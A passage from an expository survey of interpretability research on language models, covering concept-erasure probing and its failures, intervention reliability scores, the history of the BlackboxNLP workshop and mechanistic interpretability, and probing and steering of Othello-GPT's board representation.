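In the toy model, INLP deleted w along with z because w helps a probe predict z. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even when it has a perfect signal for the concept. They assume that some entries of the vector encode only the concept, such as gender, that the others encode only the main task, such as profession, and that a linear classifier can predict the concept perfectly from the concept entries alone. The probe maximises the margin, as a support vector machine does. If the main-task entries happen to separate the few points nearest the boundary by concept, the probe gives those entries weight too, because this widens the margin.

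Four equally common states are enough to show the effect. The sign of the first entry gives Z, and the sign of the second gives the answer to the main task.

| Z | Main-task answer | State | After one round of INLP | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| +1 | −1 | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

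A reader that outputs the sign of the second entry is always right and never uses Z. The second entry is uncorrelated with Z, but a support vector machine trained to predict Z still chooses the direction (1, 1), because this puts all four points at a distance of 1.41 from the boundary, while a probe based on the first entry alone leaves two of them at a distance of 1. Projecting out (1, 1) lowers the reader's accuracy from 100% to 75%. The next classifier finds (1, −1), and removing that direction too leaves nothing, so the accuracy drops to 50%. An experimenter who looked only at the accuracy would conclude that the reader uses Z.

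Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first projection damages the main-task features, that later projections can't undo the damage, and that enough rounds can destroy the whole representation. In their experiments on natural language inference, sentiment, tweets and artificial data, INLP removed more of the main-task features as the correlation between concept and task grew, until the main classifier guessed at random. When the classifier had not used the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy, however strong the correlation. They conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it depends on a good probe for the concept.

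The proof is a good reason to distrust a drop in accuracy on its own, but part of the problem is specific to the eraser. Mean projection would delete only the first entry in the example, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that mean projection and LEACE remove information more selectively than INLP. The restoration control would also reveal the error here, because Z contains no information about the missing answer, so restoring it would leave the reader at 50%. The control would not reveal the error if the main-task answer followed Z closely, as it does in the toy model.

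Another remedy is to specify what the edit has to preserve. Feder and colleagues did this in *CausaLM* (2021). *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes their method as retraining a copy of the model to obtain a counterfactual representation. The researcher names a concept to remove and *control concepts* to keep, and trains the copy accordingly. Feder and colleagues also checked their estimates on data where they knew the true effect, because they could change the concept in the text itself. This check is more direct than any control applied to the vector. But the method protects only the concepts the researcher names, and its results come from a retrained copy, which may compute its answers differently from the original.

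In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (a 2024 preprint, revised in 2025), Canby, Davies and colleagues object that the critics had demonstrated the failures only for linear removal, and only when testing whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the property again. The first objection is fair, since a method that changes a property may behave differently from one that deletes it. The second applies more to the critics' experiments than to their proof, which covers a main classifier that stays frozen during the projection.

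### Redundant copies and later repairs

If a model encodes a property more than once, removing one copy can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the property. Zeroing one copy of z in the toy model leaves reader 2's answers unchanged, and Tucker and colleagues found signs of similar copies in BERT's vectors.

A later layer can also make up for the loss by retrieving the property from elsewhere. This probably explains why, in Lasri and colleagues' experiments, erasing number at the hidden verb in layer 7 did not hurt BERT's performance, while erasing it in layer 11 lowered performance by 33 percentage points. If they had tested only layer 7, they might have concluded that number at the verb's position doesn't matter.

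Researchers can test for repair by training new probes on the layers after the edit, as Elazar and colleagues did, or prevent it by erasing the property at every layer and every position, as in concept scrubbing. If the output doesn't change after scrubbing, that is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the property. But a change in the output is harder to interpret, because each additional edit can take the network further from its normal operation, as probably happened in the scrubbed Pythia models.

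### States the network never enters

If an experimenter erases the grammatical number of "boy" from a network's representation of "The boy with the keys … the door", no sentence would normally produce the resulting vector, according to Canby and colleagues, because English has no version of "boy" without number. Changing the number from singular to plural does have a natural counterpart, "The boys with the keys". The later layers learned to process vectors that come from real sentences, and nothing in their training determines what they do with others.

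Random-direction controls address this only partly. They test whether the network still performs well after losing a given number of dimensions. If it doesn't, a drop in performance after erasure is weak evidence that the network uses the property. But random directions often miss the ones along which real vectors vary most, so removing them can change the vectors less than erasing the property does, as in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' comparison with LEACE. A network may therefore pass the control only because the random edit was milder. A stricter control would move the vectors as far as the erasure does, but in directions unrelated to the property.

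*Resampling* replaces part of the state with that part's value on another, randomly chosen input, so each inserted value is one the network really produces. In the toy model, let z′ be the value of z on the other input. The table gives the readers' accuracy in per cent.

| Edit | State | Reader 1 (first entry) | Reader 2 (sum of first two) | Reader 3 (third entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z, z, w) | 100 | 100 | 80 |
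| Resample the first entry | (z′, z, w) | 50 | 75 | 80 |
| Resample the first two together | (z′, z′, w) | 50 | 50 | 80 |

When we resample both copies together, every resulting state also occurs without the intervention, and the readers' accuracies correctly distinguish the readers that use z from the one that doesn't. Only the frequencies of the states change, with w now disagreeing with the first two entries on 50% of inputs instead of 20%.

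When we resample the first entry alone, half the states contain contradictory copies of z, which never happens in normal use. Reader 2 performs at chance on those states, so its accuracy falls to 75%. This drop correctly reveals that Reader 2 reads the first entry, which setting the entry to zero failed to reveal. In a trained network, however, it is hard to predict how the later layers would respond to these contradictions. Resampling guarantees normal values for the replaced part, but the state as a whole may still be abnormal.

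Resampling also doesn't separate z from correlated properties, because everything else stored in the replaced part changes along with it. Half of the replacements leave z unchanged, because half of the random inputs have the same z as the original. Choosing only inputs with the opposite value avoids this second problem and turns resampling into the kind of interchange intervention that Geiger and colleagues used.

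### Small edits to large vectors

A property with two or three values occupies only a few directions in a model's vectors, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. Rozanova and colleagues tested how this affects amnesic probing on a task where they knew which properties the answer depends on.

Their sentence pairs come from a fragment of natural language inference called *natural logic*. In each pair, the second sentence replaces one noun phrase of the first with a more specific, more general or unrelated one. For example, "She saw a dog" follows from "She saw a poodle". With "not", the inference runs the other way, from the general term to the specific one, so "She did not see a poodle" follows from "She did not see a dog". The correct answer thus depends on exactly two properties, the relation between the two phrases and the *monotonicity* of the context, which is the direction of inference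 it allows.

They applied INLP to the vector that goes into each model's final classification step. In separate runs, they erased the relation, the monotonicity, the combination of the two, and the correct answer. Two versions of RoBERTa, fine-tuned partly on the HELP dataset, got about 80% of the pairs right. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the erased property, in per cent, and the change in the models' accuracy, in percentage points.

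| Property erased | HELP version: probe before → after | HELP version: change in task accuracy | Double fine-tuned version: probe before → after | Double fine-tuned version: change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 80.58 → 40.23 | +0.06 | 62.70 → 26.21 | +0.11 |
| Monotonicity | 87.65 → 41.43 | −0.09 | 89.79 → 46.51 | 0 |
| Combination of the two | 64.48 → 20.53 | +0.32 | 57.64 → 8.08 | −1.67 |
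| Correct answer | 78.05 → 40.56 | −1.57 | 82.80 → 57.86 | −16.53 |

Amnesic probing would suggest that the models use neither the relation nor the monotonicity. Rozanova and colleagues call these results unexpected and treat them as evidence against the method. The method could still be right about each property alone. The earlier layers may have already computed the answer, in which case the final step needs only the answer and the two properties are left over. This doesn't explain the third row, because the relation and monotonicity together determine the answer, and erasing their combination should erase the answer too.

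The last row is the most instructive, since a classification step can't work without information about the answer. Rozanova and colleagues describe the effect of erasing the answer as almost nil. That is true of the HELP version, but the double fine-tuned version lost 16.53 points. The other three models in their study got only 46 to 57% of the pairs right before any erasure, so their results are less informative. In the two BERT models among them, the score of the probe for the answer changed by less than half a point, which means that INLP had erased almost nothing.

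Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the vectors are highly redundant and that INLP removed too little of them. They did not measure redundancy, and it can't fully explain the result if the final step is linear, as they say. The final step of the HELP version still got 78% of the pairs right after the erasure. A linear step with that accuracy is nearly a linear probe for the answer, and INLP should have continued until such probes failed, however redundant the vectors were. Either the erasure was incomplete, or the final step can use information that linear probes can't extract. The second is realistic because the standard classification heads for BERT and RoBERTa contain a nonlinear layer.

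The random control was no help here. Removing a few random directions from such a large vector hardly ever affected accuracy, so the effects of the real and random edits were both near zero. Rozanova and colleagues therefore reversed the edit. If P is INLP's projection matrix, amnesic probing passes on Ph. Their *mnestic* probing passes on only what INLP would have removed:

h − Ph

They added the directions in the order INLP found them and recorded the model's accuracy at each step. Accuracy rose steeply with directions for the correct answer or the combination of properties, much faster than with random directions. It rose almost as fast with directions for the relation. For monotonicity, the rise was not clearly faster than with random directions, so they drew no conclusion about that property.

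Keeping only some directions works well when the network stores a property more than once. If we keep just the first entry of the toy model's state, we get (z, 0, 0). Reader 2 is still right every time, so this copy of z is enough for it, while reader 3 falls to chance. But this test only shows that the directions we keep are sufficient for the output, not that the network needs them. Correlated properties also remain a problem. If a probe for z found only the third entry, keeping that entry would leave reader 3 at its usual 80%, even though reader 3 doesn't use z.

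In random controls for mnestic probing, Rozanova and colleagues found that keeping only three randomly chosen directions could preserve the model's original accuracy or leave it far lower. They warn against relying on a single random baseline, because one that happens to preserve accuracy could make an important property look irrelevant.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Because so much depends on whether the edit did what the experimenter intended, Canby and colleagues propose measuring that separately, before looking at the model's output. They score the edit on *completeness*, which is how fully it changed the target property, and *intervention selectivity*, which is how little it changed other properties.

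Both scores come from *validation probes*. These are classifiers that play no part in making the edit, and they output a probability for each value of a property. The scores compare lists of probabilities using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

For an edit that changes the property to a new value, completeness is

C = 1 − δ(p_after, p_goal)

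where p_goal gives the new value a probability of 1. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an edit from singular to plural, the distance is 0.1 and completeness is 0.9.

For an edit that removes a property with k values, the goal is an equal probability for every value. The largest possible distance from that goal is (k − 1)/k, so they rescale:

C = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(p_after, p_equal)

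If the probe still assigns probability 0.8 to "singular" and 0.2 to "plural", the distance from equal probabilities is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Selectivity compares the probe for some other property before and after the edit:

S = 1 − δ(p_after, p_before)/m

where m is the largest shift that was possible from the original probabilities. Suppose the other property is the number of the last noun before the verb, and its probe changes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is 0.2, m is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75.

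*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two averages over the test set:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

In the examples, reliability is 0.82 for the edit that changes number and 0.52 for the one that removes it. Because reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, it stays low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

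Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT, using Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences. The target property was the number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of the last noun before the hidden verb, when that noun was not the subject. They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes behind the edits, another 40% for the validation probes and the remaining 20% for testing. They selected the validation probes' training data so that the two properties were independent. Otherwise, a probe for the subject's number could have learned to use the other noun's number as well, the problem Kumar and colleagues identified.

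The table gives the last-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on fooling classifiers. They follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe towards the new value and limit how much any entry of the vector may change.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
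| FGSM | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With every method, stronger edits were more complete but less selective. AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12 and the nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while INLP and R-LACE came last in nearly every layer. The most informative comparison is between INLP and AlterRep, because they used the same classifiers and differed only in whether they deleted or reversed what those classifiers had found. Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective way to test what a model uses.

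The low completeness scores for removal depend on how one defines the goal. Suppose an eraser turns every vector into the same point, which leaves no information about number, and the validation probe gives that point a 0.9 probability of "singular". Completeness is then only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, despite total removal. Validation probes train only on intact vectors, so they don't learn to give erased ones equal probabilities of singular and plural. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the low scores come from the lack of any real input without number, rather than from the particular methods.

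Their choice is still defensible for a frozen network, because its later layers can't adapt either and may treat the erased vector as singular, as Solinsky and Pakhomov's findings suggest for Pythia. But the probe and the later layers may treat it differently. A low score therefore shows that the probe was not neutral, but it doesn't show that the network could still read the property.

The abstract of the December 2025 version of *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* reports that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones. This differs from the preprint's results for the last layers, where AlterRep did best. The abstract still reports a trade-off between completeness and selectivity, but omits the preprint's claim that removal is far less reliable.

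In May 2026, Khorasani and colleagues used the same scores for their method HDMI, which moves the state along the gradient of the model's own output scores and needs no probe to find a direction. These are their last-layer results on the agreement sentences, for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and for Pythia-70M:

| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
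|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

HDMI had the highest reliability in both models. Lowering the original verb's score mattered as well as raising the new verb's score. When the researchers only raised the new verb's score, completeness in Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74. AlterRep's selectivity in Pythia was less than half of what Canby and colleagues had found in BERT, so a method's reliability in one model poorly predicts its reliability in another. Khorasani and colleagues did not test any removal methods, so their results don't show how removal compares with counterfactual edits in these models.

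They also tested the methods on sentence pairs from CausalGym, a benchmark for such interventions, where the property to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition. On one agreement task, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models. Perhaps the prepositions hardly varied in those sentences, in which case the score could not have detected side effects.

### Are probes fit to judge interventions?

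Researchers turned to interventions because a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses a property, so using probes to check whether an intervention worked may seem circular.

The validation probe is used only to check whether the edit changed the encoding. The model's output then shows whether that change matters, so the procedure is not strictly circular. Similarly, psychologists who use a sad film to study how sadness affects memory first ask viewers whether the film made them sad.

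A validation probe can miss the same information as the probe used to make the edit. Suppose both read only the first entry of the toy model's state, and the edit reverses that entry, giving (−z, z, w). The validation probe measures a complete change in z, a probe for w measures no change, and reliability is a perfect 1. Yet a reader that uses only the second entry gives the same answers as before, so an experimenter who trusted the score would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use z. Training the two probes on separate data doesn't prevent this, because both may rely on the same copy of z in any sample. A validation probe that gave equal weight to both copies couldn't determine z after the edit, and completeness would be only 0.5.

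Selectivity has a similar gap because it covers only the properties researchers choose to measure. Canby and colleagues measured only one, the grammatical number of the last noun, so an edit that preserved it but scrambled tense would still have received a perfect selectivity score.

HDMI avoids the shared preference by taking its direction from the output instead of a probe, but it has a different problem. In grammatical sentences, the correct verb form always matches the subject's number, so a validation probe trained on the last layer's vector just before the verb may detect that the model is about to predict "are", rather than that it has encoded a plural subject. An edit that directly favours "are" would then count as a complete change of subject number, even if the model still encoded the original number. Khorasani and colleagues judge their edits only by validation probes, so the high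 completeness they report can't rule this out. Linzen's sentences can separate the subject's number from that of another noun, but not from that of the correct verb.

The size of an edit's effect on the model's behaviour can't serve as a general measure of the edit's quality, because even a perfect edit would have no effect if the model ignored the edited property. In BERT, Canby and colleagues found that more complete and reliable edits generally had larger effects on agreement, and AlterRep reversed the model's choice of verb almost every time at most settings. They take this as support for their scores, but acknowledge that it is support only if BERT uses the subject's number.

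A test whose correct result is known avoids both problems. *CausaLM* compares its estimates with effects measured by changing the text. Rozanova and colleagues erased the answer itself, which the last step of a working classifier has to use. This lowered the HELP version's score by only 1.57 points, so the procedure could miss a property the model needs. The near-zero effects for the relation and the monotonicity in that model are therefore not evidence that it ignores them. In the double fine-tuned version, erasing the answer lowered the score by 16.53 points, so the zero effect for monotonicity at the last step deserves more weight.

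## The BlackboxNLP workshops and the move from probing to intervention

Many of the researchers behind the experiments described so far work in natural language processing (NLP). Since 2018 they have had a yearly workshop on this kind of research, BlackboxNLP. Its programmes, reports and calls for papers show what the community accepted as evidence at different times.

### The first edition

Tal Linzen, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi founded the BlackboxNLP workshop and first held it in Brussels on 1 November 2018, at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Linzen had led the study of agreement in LSTMs two years earlier. In the proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2018), they wrote that neural networks had become more accurate but less well understood. They wanted to bring together people who were using ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience to try to find out what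 representations and computations the networks learn.

Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) reported on the workshop in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. They counted 75 submissions (the proceedings give 76), and more than 600 people signed up. They grouped the work into four themes: changing a network's input, decoding information from its representations, building networks that are easier to explain, and testing networks on simplified or formal languages.

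In at least six of the works they describe, researchers trained classifiers on representations. Zhang and Bowman presented their results on untrained encoders there, and Giulianelli and colleagues presented their probes for grammatical number. The other four were:

- Sommerauer and Fokkens tested which semantic properties a classifier can find in word vectors. Properties that concern how people interact with a thing seemed easier to find than perceptual ones.
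- Raganato and Tiedemann probed a Transformer trained to translate. They found syntactic information at every layer, while semantic information was easier to decode from higher layers. Tenney and colleagues reported a similar order in BERT the following year.
- Kementchedjhieva and Lopez tested whether a model that takes in text letter by letter represents the parts of words and their grammatical class.
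- Bacon and Regier probed for the tense of the main verb, but chose sentences such as "we know who won", where another verb has a different tense. A probe that succeeds by detecting the most common tense, as it could in Conneau and colleagues' data, gets no help from that shortcut here.

Giulianelli and colleagues' paper was the only work in the report that involved editing a network's hidden states, and it won the best paper prize. The same programme therefore included both the main objection to probing and an early response to it. Some of the other participants later studied whether networks use the information they encode. Ravfogel, who presented a study of agreement in Basque, went on to develop INLP, and Sommerauer and Fokkens took part in the replication of amnesic probing.

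Alishahi and colleagues were dissatisfied with how researchers evaluated the new methods, on which there was no consensus. Some papers relied on whether the conclusions matched existing intuitions. Others asked people to rate explanations, but an explanation that seems reasonable to a person need not be the reason for the model's decision. Alishahi and colleagues called for agreed benchmarks and for shared tasks, in which several teams try their methods on the same problem.

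### Comparing the programmes

Paper titles give a rough measure of how the workshop changed. The table covers full papers and extended abstracts from 2018 and from BlackboxNLP (2025), excluding the 2025 shared-task papers. A title counts as naming an intervention if it mentions steering, editing, patching or otherwise altering a network's internal states or weights.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
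| Papers and abstracts | 56 | 54 |
| Title names probes, diagnostic classifiers or auxiliary tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Title names an intervention inside the network | 0 | 8 |
| Title contains "mechanism", "mechanisms" or "mechanistic" | 0 | 3 |

Probing did not disappear as interventions became common, but it moved to the margins of the programme. In 2025, all three titles that mention probing belong to abstracts outside the proceedings, while six of the 28 full papers name an intervention. One of the six is about steering the internal activations of models that write code to understand why they predict the wrong types.

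Only three of the six probing works from 2018 named the method in their titles, and Giulianelli and colleagues' title doesn't clearly indicate the intervention. Comparing titles therefore shows the direction of the change better than its size.

The BlackboxNLP prizes don't show the same progression from probing to intervention. The 2018 winner already contained an intervention. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, by Vamvas and Sennrich, won in 2021. Contrastive evaluation compares the scores that a model gives to two nearly identical texts, as Goldberg's test of BERT did, and doesn't require looking inside the model. Behavioural tests like this remained part of the field alongside probing and intervention.

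Belinkov's review of probing, subtitled "Promises, Shortcomings, and Advances", circulated from February 2021 and appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2022. The advances it covers include amnesic probing and other experiments that intervene on representations. Belinkov was a member of the BlackboxNLP community who had served on the workshop's first programme committee, and he also co-edited the 2021 proceedings and helped organise the 2025 edition. Later researchers cite the review for different faults of probing, such as the lack of proper baselines and the tendency of probes to memorise. Researchers who had used probes themselves had thus come to share the criticism of probing.

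### Mechanistic interpretability

Meanwhile, another group had begun to study the internals of language models under the name *mechanistic interpretability*. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who used it in 2020 for work on image classifiers. Most interpretability research on images at the time produced saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a decision. Olah wanted a separate name for working out what neurons compute, based on their weights, and how groups of them form *circuits*.

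The group around this work turned to language models in 2021. Many members came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human existence and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed publishing because it might speed up dangerous developments. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know the group existed. Its members may have interpreted NLP researchers' absence from their forums as a lack of interest.

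According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people now use "mechanistic interpretability" in four senses:

- research that finds the causal mechanisms linking a network's input to its output through its internal representations
- any research on a network's internals
- research by the community that grew out of Olah's work
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

A plain probe is not mechanistic in the first sense because it doesn't establish a causal link. Amnesic probing arguably is mechanistic in that sense, although NLP researchers developed it independently of Olah's group. The third sense classifies research by who did it rather than by method.

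When the newer group began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it ignored their work. Belinkov wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of research on its topic. Another researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe support the complaint with a number of precedents:

| Method in mechanistic interpretability | Earlier work in NLP |
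|---|---|
| Activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another | Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020; a popular guide credited a paper from 2022 |
| Steering vectors, which shift a model's state in a chosen direction | Analogies by arithmetic on word vectors |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse encodings of language data, from 2018 |
| Using interventions to check the features that autoencoders find | Giulianelli and colleagues and Elazar and colleagues, who did the same for probes |

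They also say that the newer group repeated older debates about correlation and causation, and about how flexible a map from representations to concepts may be. They conclude that the group's methods and goals were new in computer vision but were "a direct continuation of the existing field" for language.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers made a different claim to novelty. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that they replied that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. The best example is the *induction head*. After the sequence "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because one attention head, helped by another, looks for the token that followed an earlier "A". NLP researchers had already described what individual heads do, but even Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining how two heads work together went further. Neel Nanda, a leading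 figure in the group, avoided a strict definition of the field in his 2022 guide and wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

Both accounts are partly right. The precedents in the table are real, but they don't prove that later researchers borrowed from them or that the later work added nothing. Saphra and Wiegreffe thank Olah and Nanda for discussions, but Saphra had presented work at the first BlackboxNLP, so their history comes from the older community. *Unboxing the Black Box* is less accurate about the order of events. It describes interpretability research in NLP as a result of the mechanistic work on images, but the workshop was already running two years before Olah introduced the term. It also presents AI safety as the goal that united the two groups, but the founders of BlackboxNLP did not mention safety in their statement of aims.

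The dates also show that the move towards intervention in NLP did not begin with the newer group. Giulianelli and colleagues edited hidden states in 2018, and both mediation analysis and amnesic probing date from 2020. The newer group's influence is easier to see in the funding, the many new researchers and the interest in circuits that followed. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the group with interpretability's new popularity.

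BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide in 2023. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had tried to publish at general machine-learning conferences but not at specialised NLP venues. Nanda and colleagues did, however, publish a paper on linear representations at that year's workshop. By 2025 the organisers listed mechanistic interpretability first among the workshop's topics, with probing further down.

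### A competition judged by interventions

In 2025 the workshop ran the kind of shared task its founders had asked for, based on the MIB benchmark. The organisers' report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describes two tracks. Both score methods by intervening on the model, so high probe accuracy alone does not improve a method's score.

In the first track, teams had to find the circuit behind a behaviour, here a small set of components and connections that can produce it. To test a circuit, the organisers give every component outside it the value it would have on a different input, chosen so that the correct answer changes. If the circuit is right, the model should still prefer the original answer. Let m be the margin by which it does so. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

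f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where "empty" means that every component takes its value from the other input. If the margin is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, f is 7/8, or 0.875. The organisers compute f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. One of their two final scores measures how far f stays from 1 across those sizes, so 0 is perfect.

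Three teams entered this track with eight methods. Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections. No method was best on both scores. The organisers report notable gains, but some tasks left little room for improvement. When GPT-2 had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", random circuits scored 0.75, the best existing methods 0.03 and the best new ones 0.02, where lower is better.

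Hirlimann and colleagues entered the second track, on locating variables in hidden vectors, with two extensions of distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns which subspace to swap. One extension adds a small nonlinear network during training, and the other adds only a function that squeezes each feature into the range from −1 to 1. The table shows the percentage of swaps that changed the output of Llama 3.1 8B as predicted, averaged over layers. A dash means there is no result.

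| Variable | DAS | With squeezing function | With nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Answer to a multiple-choice question | 94 | – | 95 |
| Position of that answer | 77 | – | 81 |
| Whether to carry the one in addition | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains are large for facts about cities and small or absent elsewhere. The more flexible extension did no better on the city facts than the simpler one, so the added flexibility doesn't explain the improvement there. The organisers still repeat Sutter and colleagues' warning about flexible maps and ask for more controls. They also state that the nonlinear network operates only during training, which may make the danger smaller here.

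Four teams is few compared with the workshop's 99 submissions that year, so the task is better evidence of the standard the organisers wanted to set than of what most participants did.

### The 2026 edition

The ninth workshop is due to take place in Budapest on 28 October 2026, according to BlackboxNLP. The *Call for Papers* lists mechanistic interpretability and decoding information from representations among its many topics. It also announces a special track for reproducing established results, because popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The organisers ask for effect sizes, tests on other datasets and models, and controls such as random baselines.

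A separate Reproducibility Challenge, with a deadline of 31 July, invited researchers to recheck published papers and welcomed negative results. Zhang and Bowman had raised the problem of random networks for probes at the first workshop. In the challenge description, the BlackboxNLP organisers apply the same warning to probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis, so they now expect researchers who intervene on networks to address it too.

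## Whether the direction that decodes a property also controls it

An edit that makes a network choose the wrong verb form tests whether the network uses grammatical number, but it also controls the network. Researchers call such an edit *steering* when the goal is to change the model's output. Barez and colleagues list steering and monitoring (reading a model's state while it runs) among the ways in which knowledge of a model's internals could make AI safer. Monitoring needs a direction that predicts the property well, while steering needs one that the later layers respond to. In one small network, the same direction does both.

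### A board inside a game-playing network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. The training data contained 20 million games of random legal moves, but not the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network whose training games used only three of the four possible opening moves still predicted an illegal move in just 0.02% of cases.

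Keeping track of the board would help with this task, so they trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time at the network's best layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network.

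To test whether the network uses this information, they picked a square, changed the hidden vector by gradient descent until it encoded a different state for that square, and let the network predict the next move. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers take in unedited information from earlier moves and partly undo the change. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. The error count is the number of legal moves missing from the top N plus the number of illegal moves included, so it rises if the edit fails to change the square or scrambles other squares that affect which moves are legal.

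The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is stronger evidence because the network can't have learned from its training games which moves go with an impossible board.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem lay in the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and what matters for a move is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. They therefore relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty". These are the accuracies at the best layer, in per cent:

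| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8%. The reported baseline of 34 to 37% for an untrained network is hard to interpret, because always answering "empty" would score higher.

The labels matter so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move. Let p be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is, and let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc is black when pm = +1. If the vector contains p and m as separate entries, a nonlinear probe can multiply them, but a linear probe can't, just as it could not recover z from the state (r, rz). A linear probe can still tell empty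 squares from occupied ones and guess the colour of each disc. With 53% of squares empty, its accuracy would be 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to the 75% that the linear probe reached.

Nanda and colleagues then steered the network by adding a multiple of the linear probe's direction to the vector at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear edit and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left 0.02 errors. In Othello-GPT, the direction that decodes a square therefore also controls it. The earlier nonlinear edit could work before anyone knew this code because, if the player to move stays the same, turning a black disc white also switches it between "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same code in its own version of Othello-GPT, where a linear probe could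 read it even in a single-layer network.

Editing the network's board representation changes its moves, but this doesn't show that the network always works out its moves from that representation. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct set of legal moves from an earlier layer than the first one that had all 64 squares correct. They suggest that the network has a simpler way to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation late in the game still worked, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network responds to the representation even at a stage where it often seems able to find the moves without it.

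### Directions for truth

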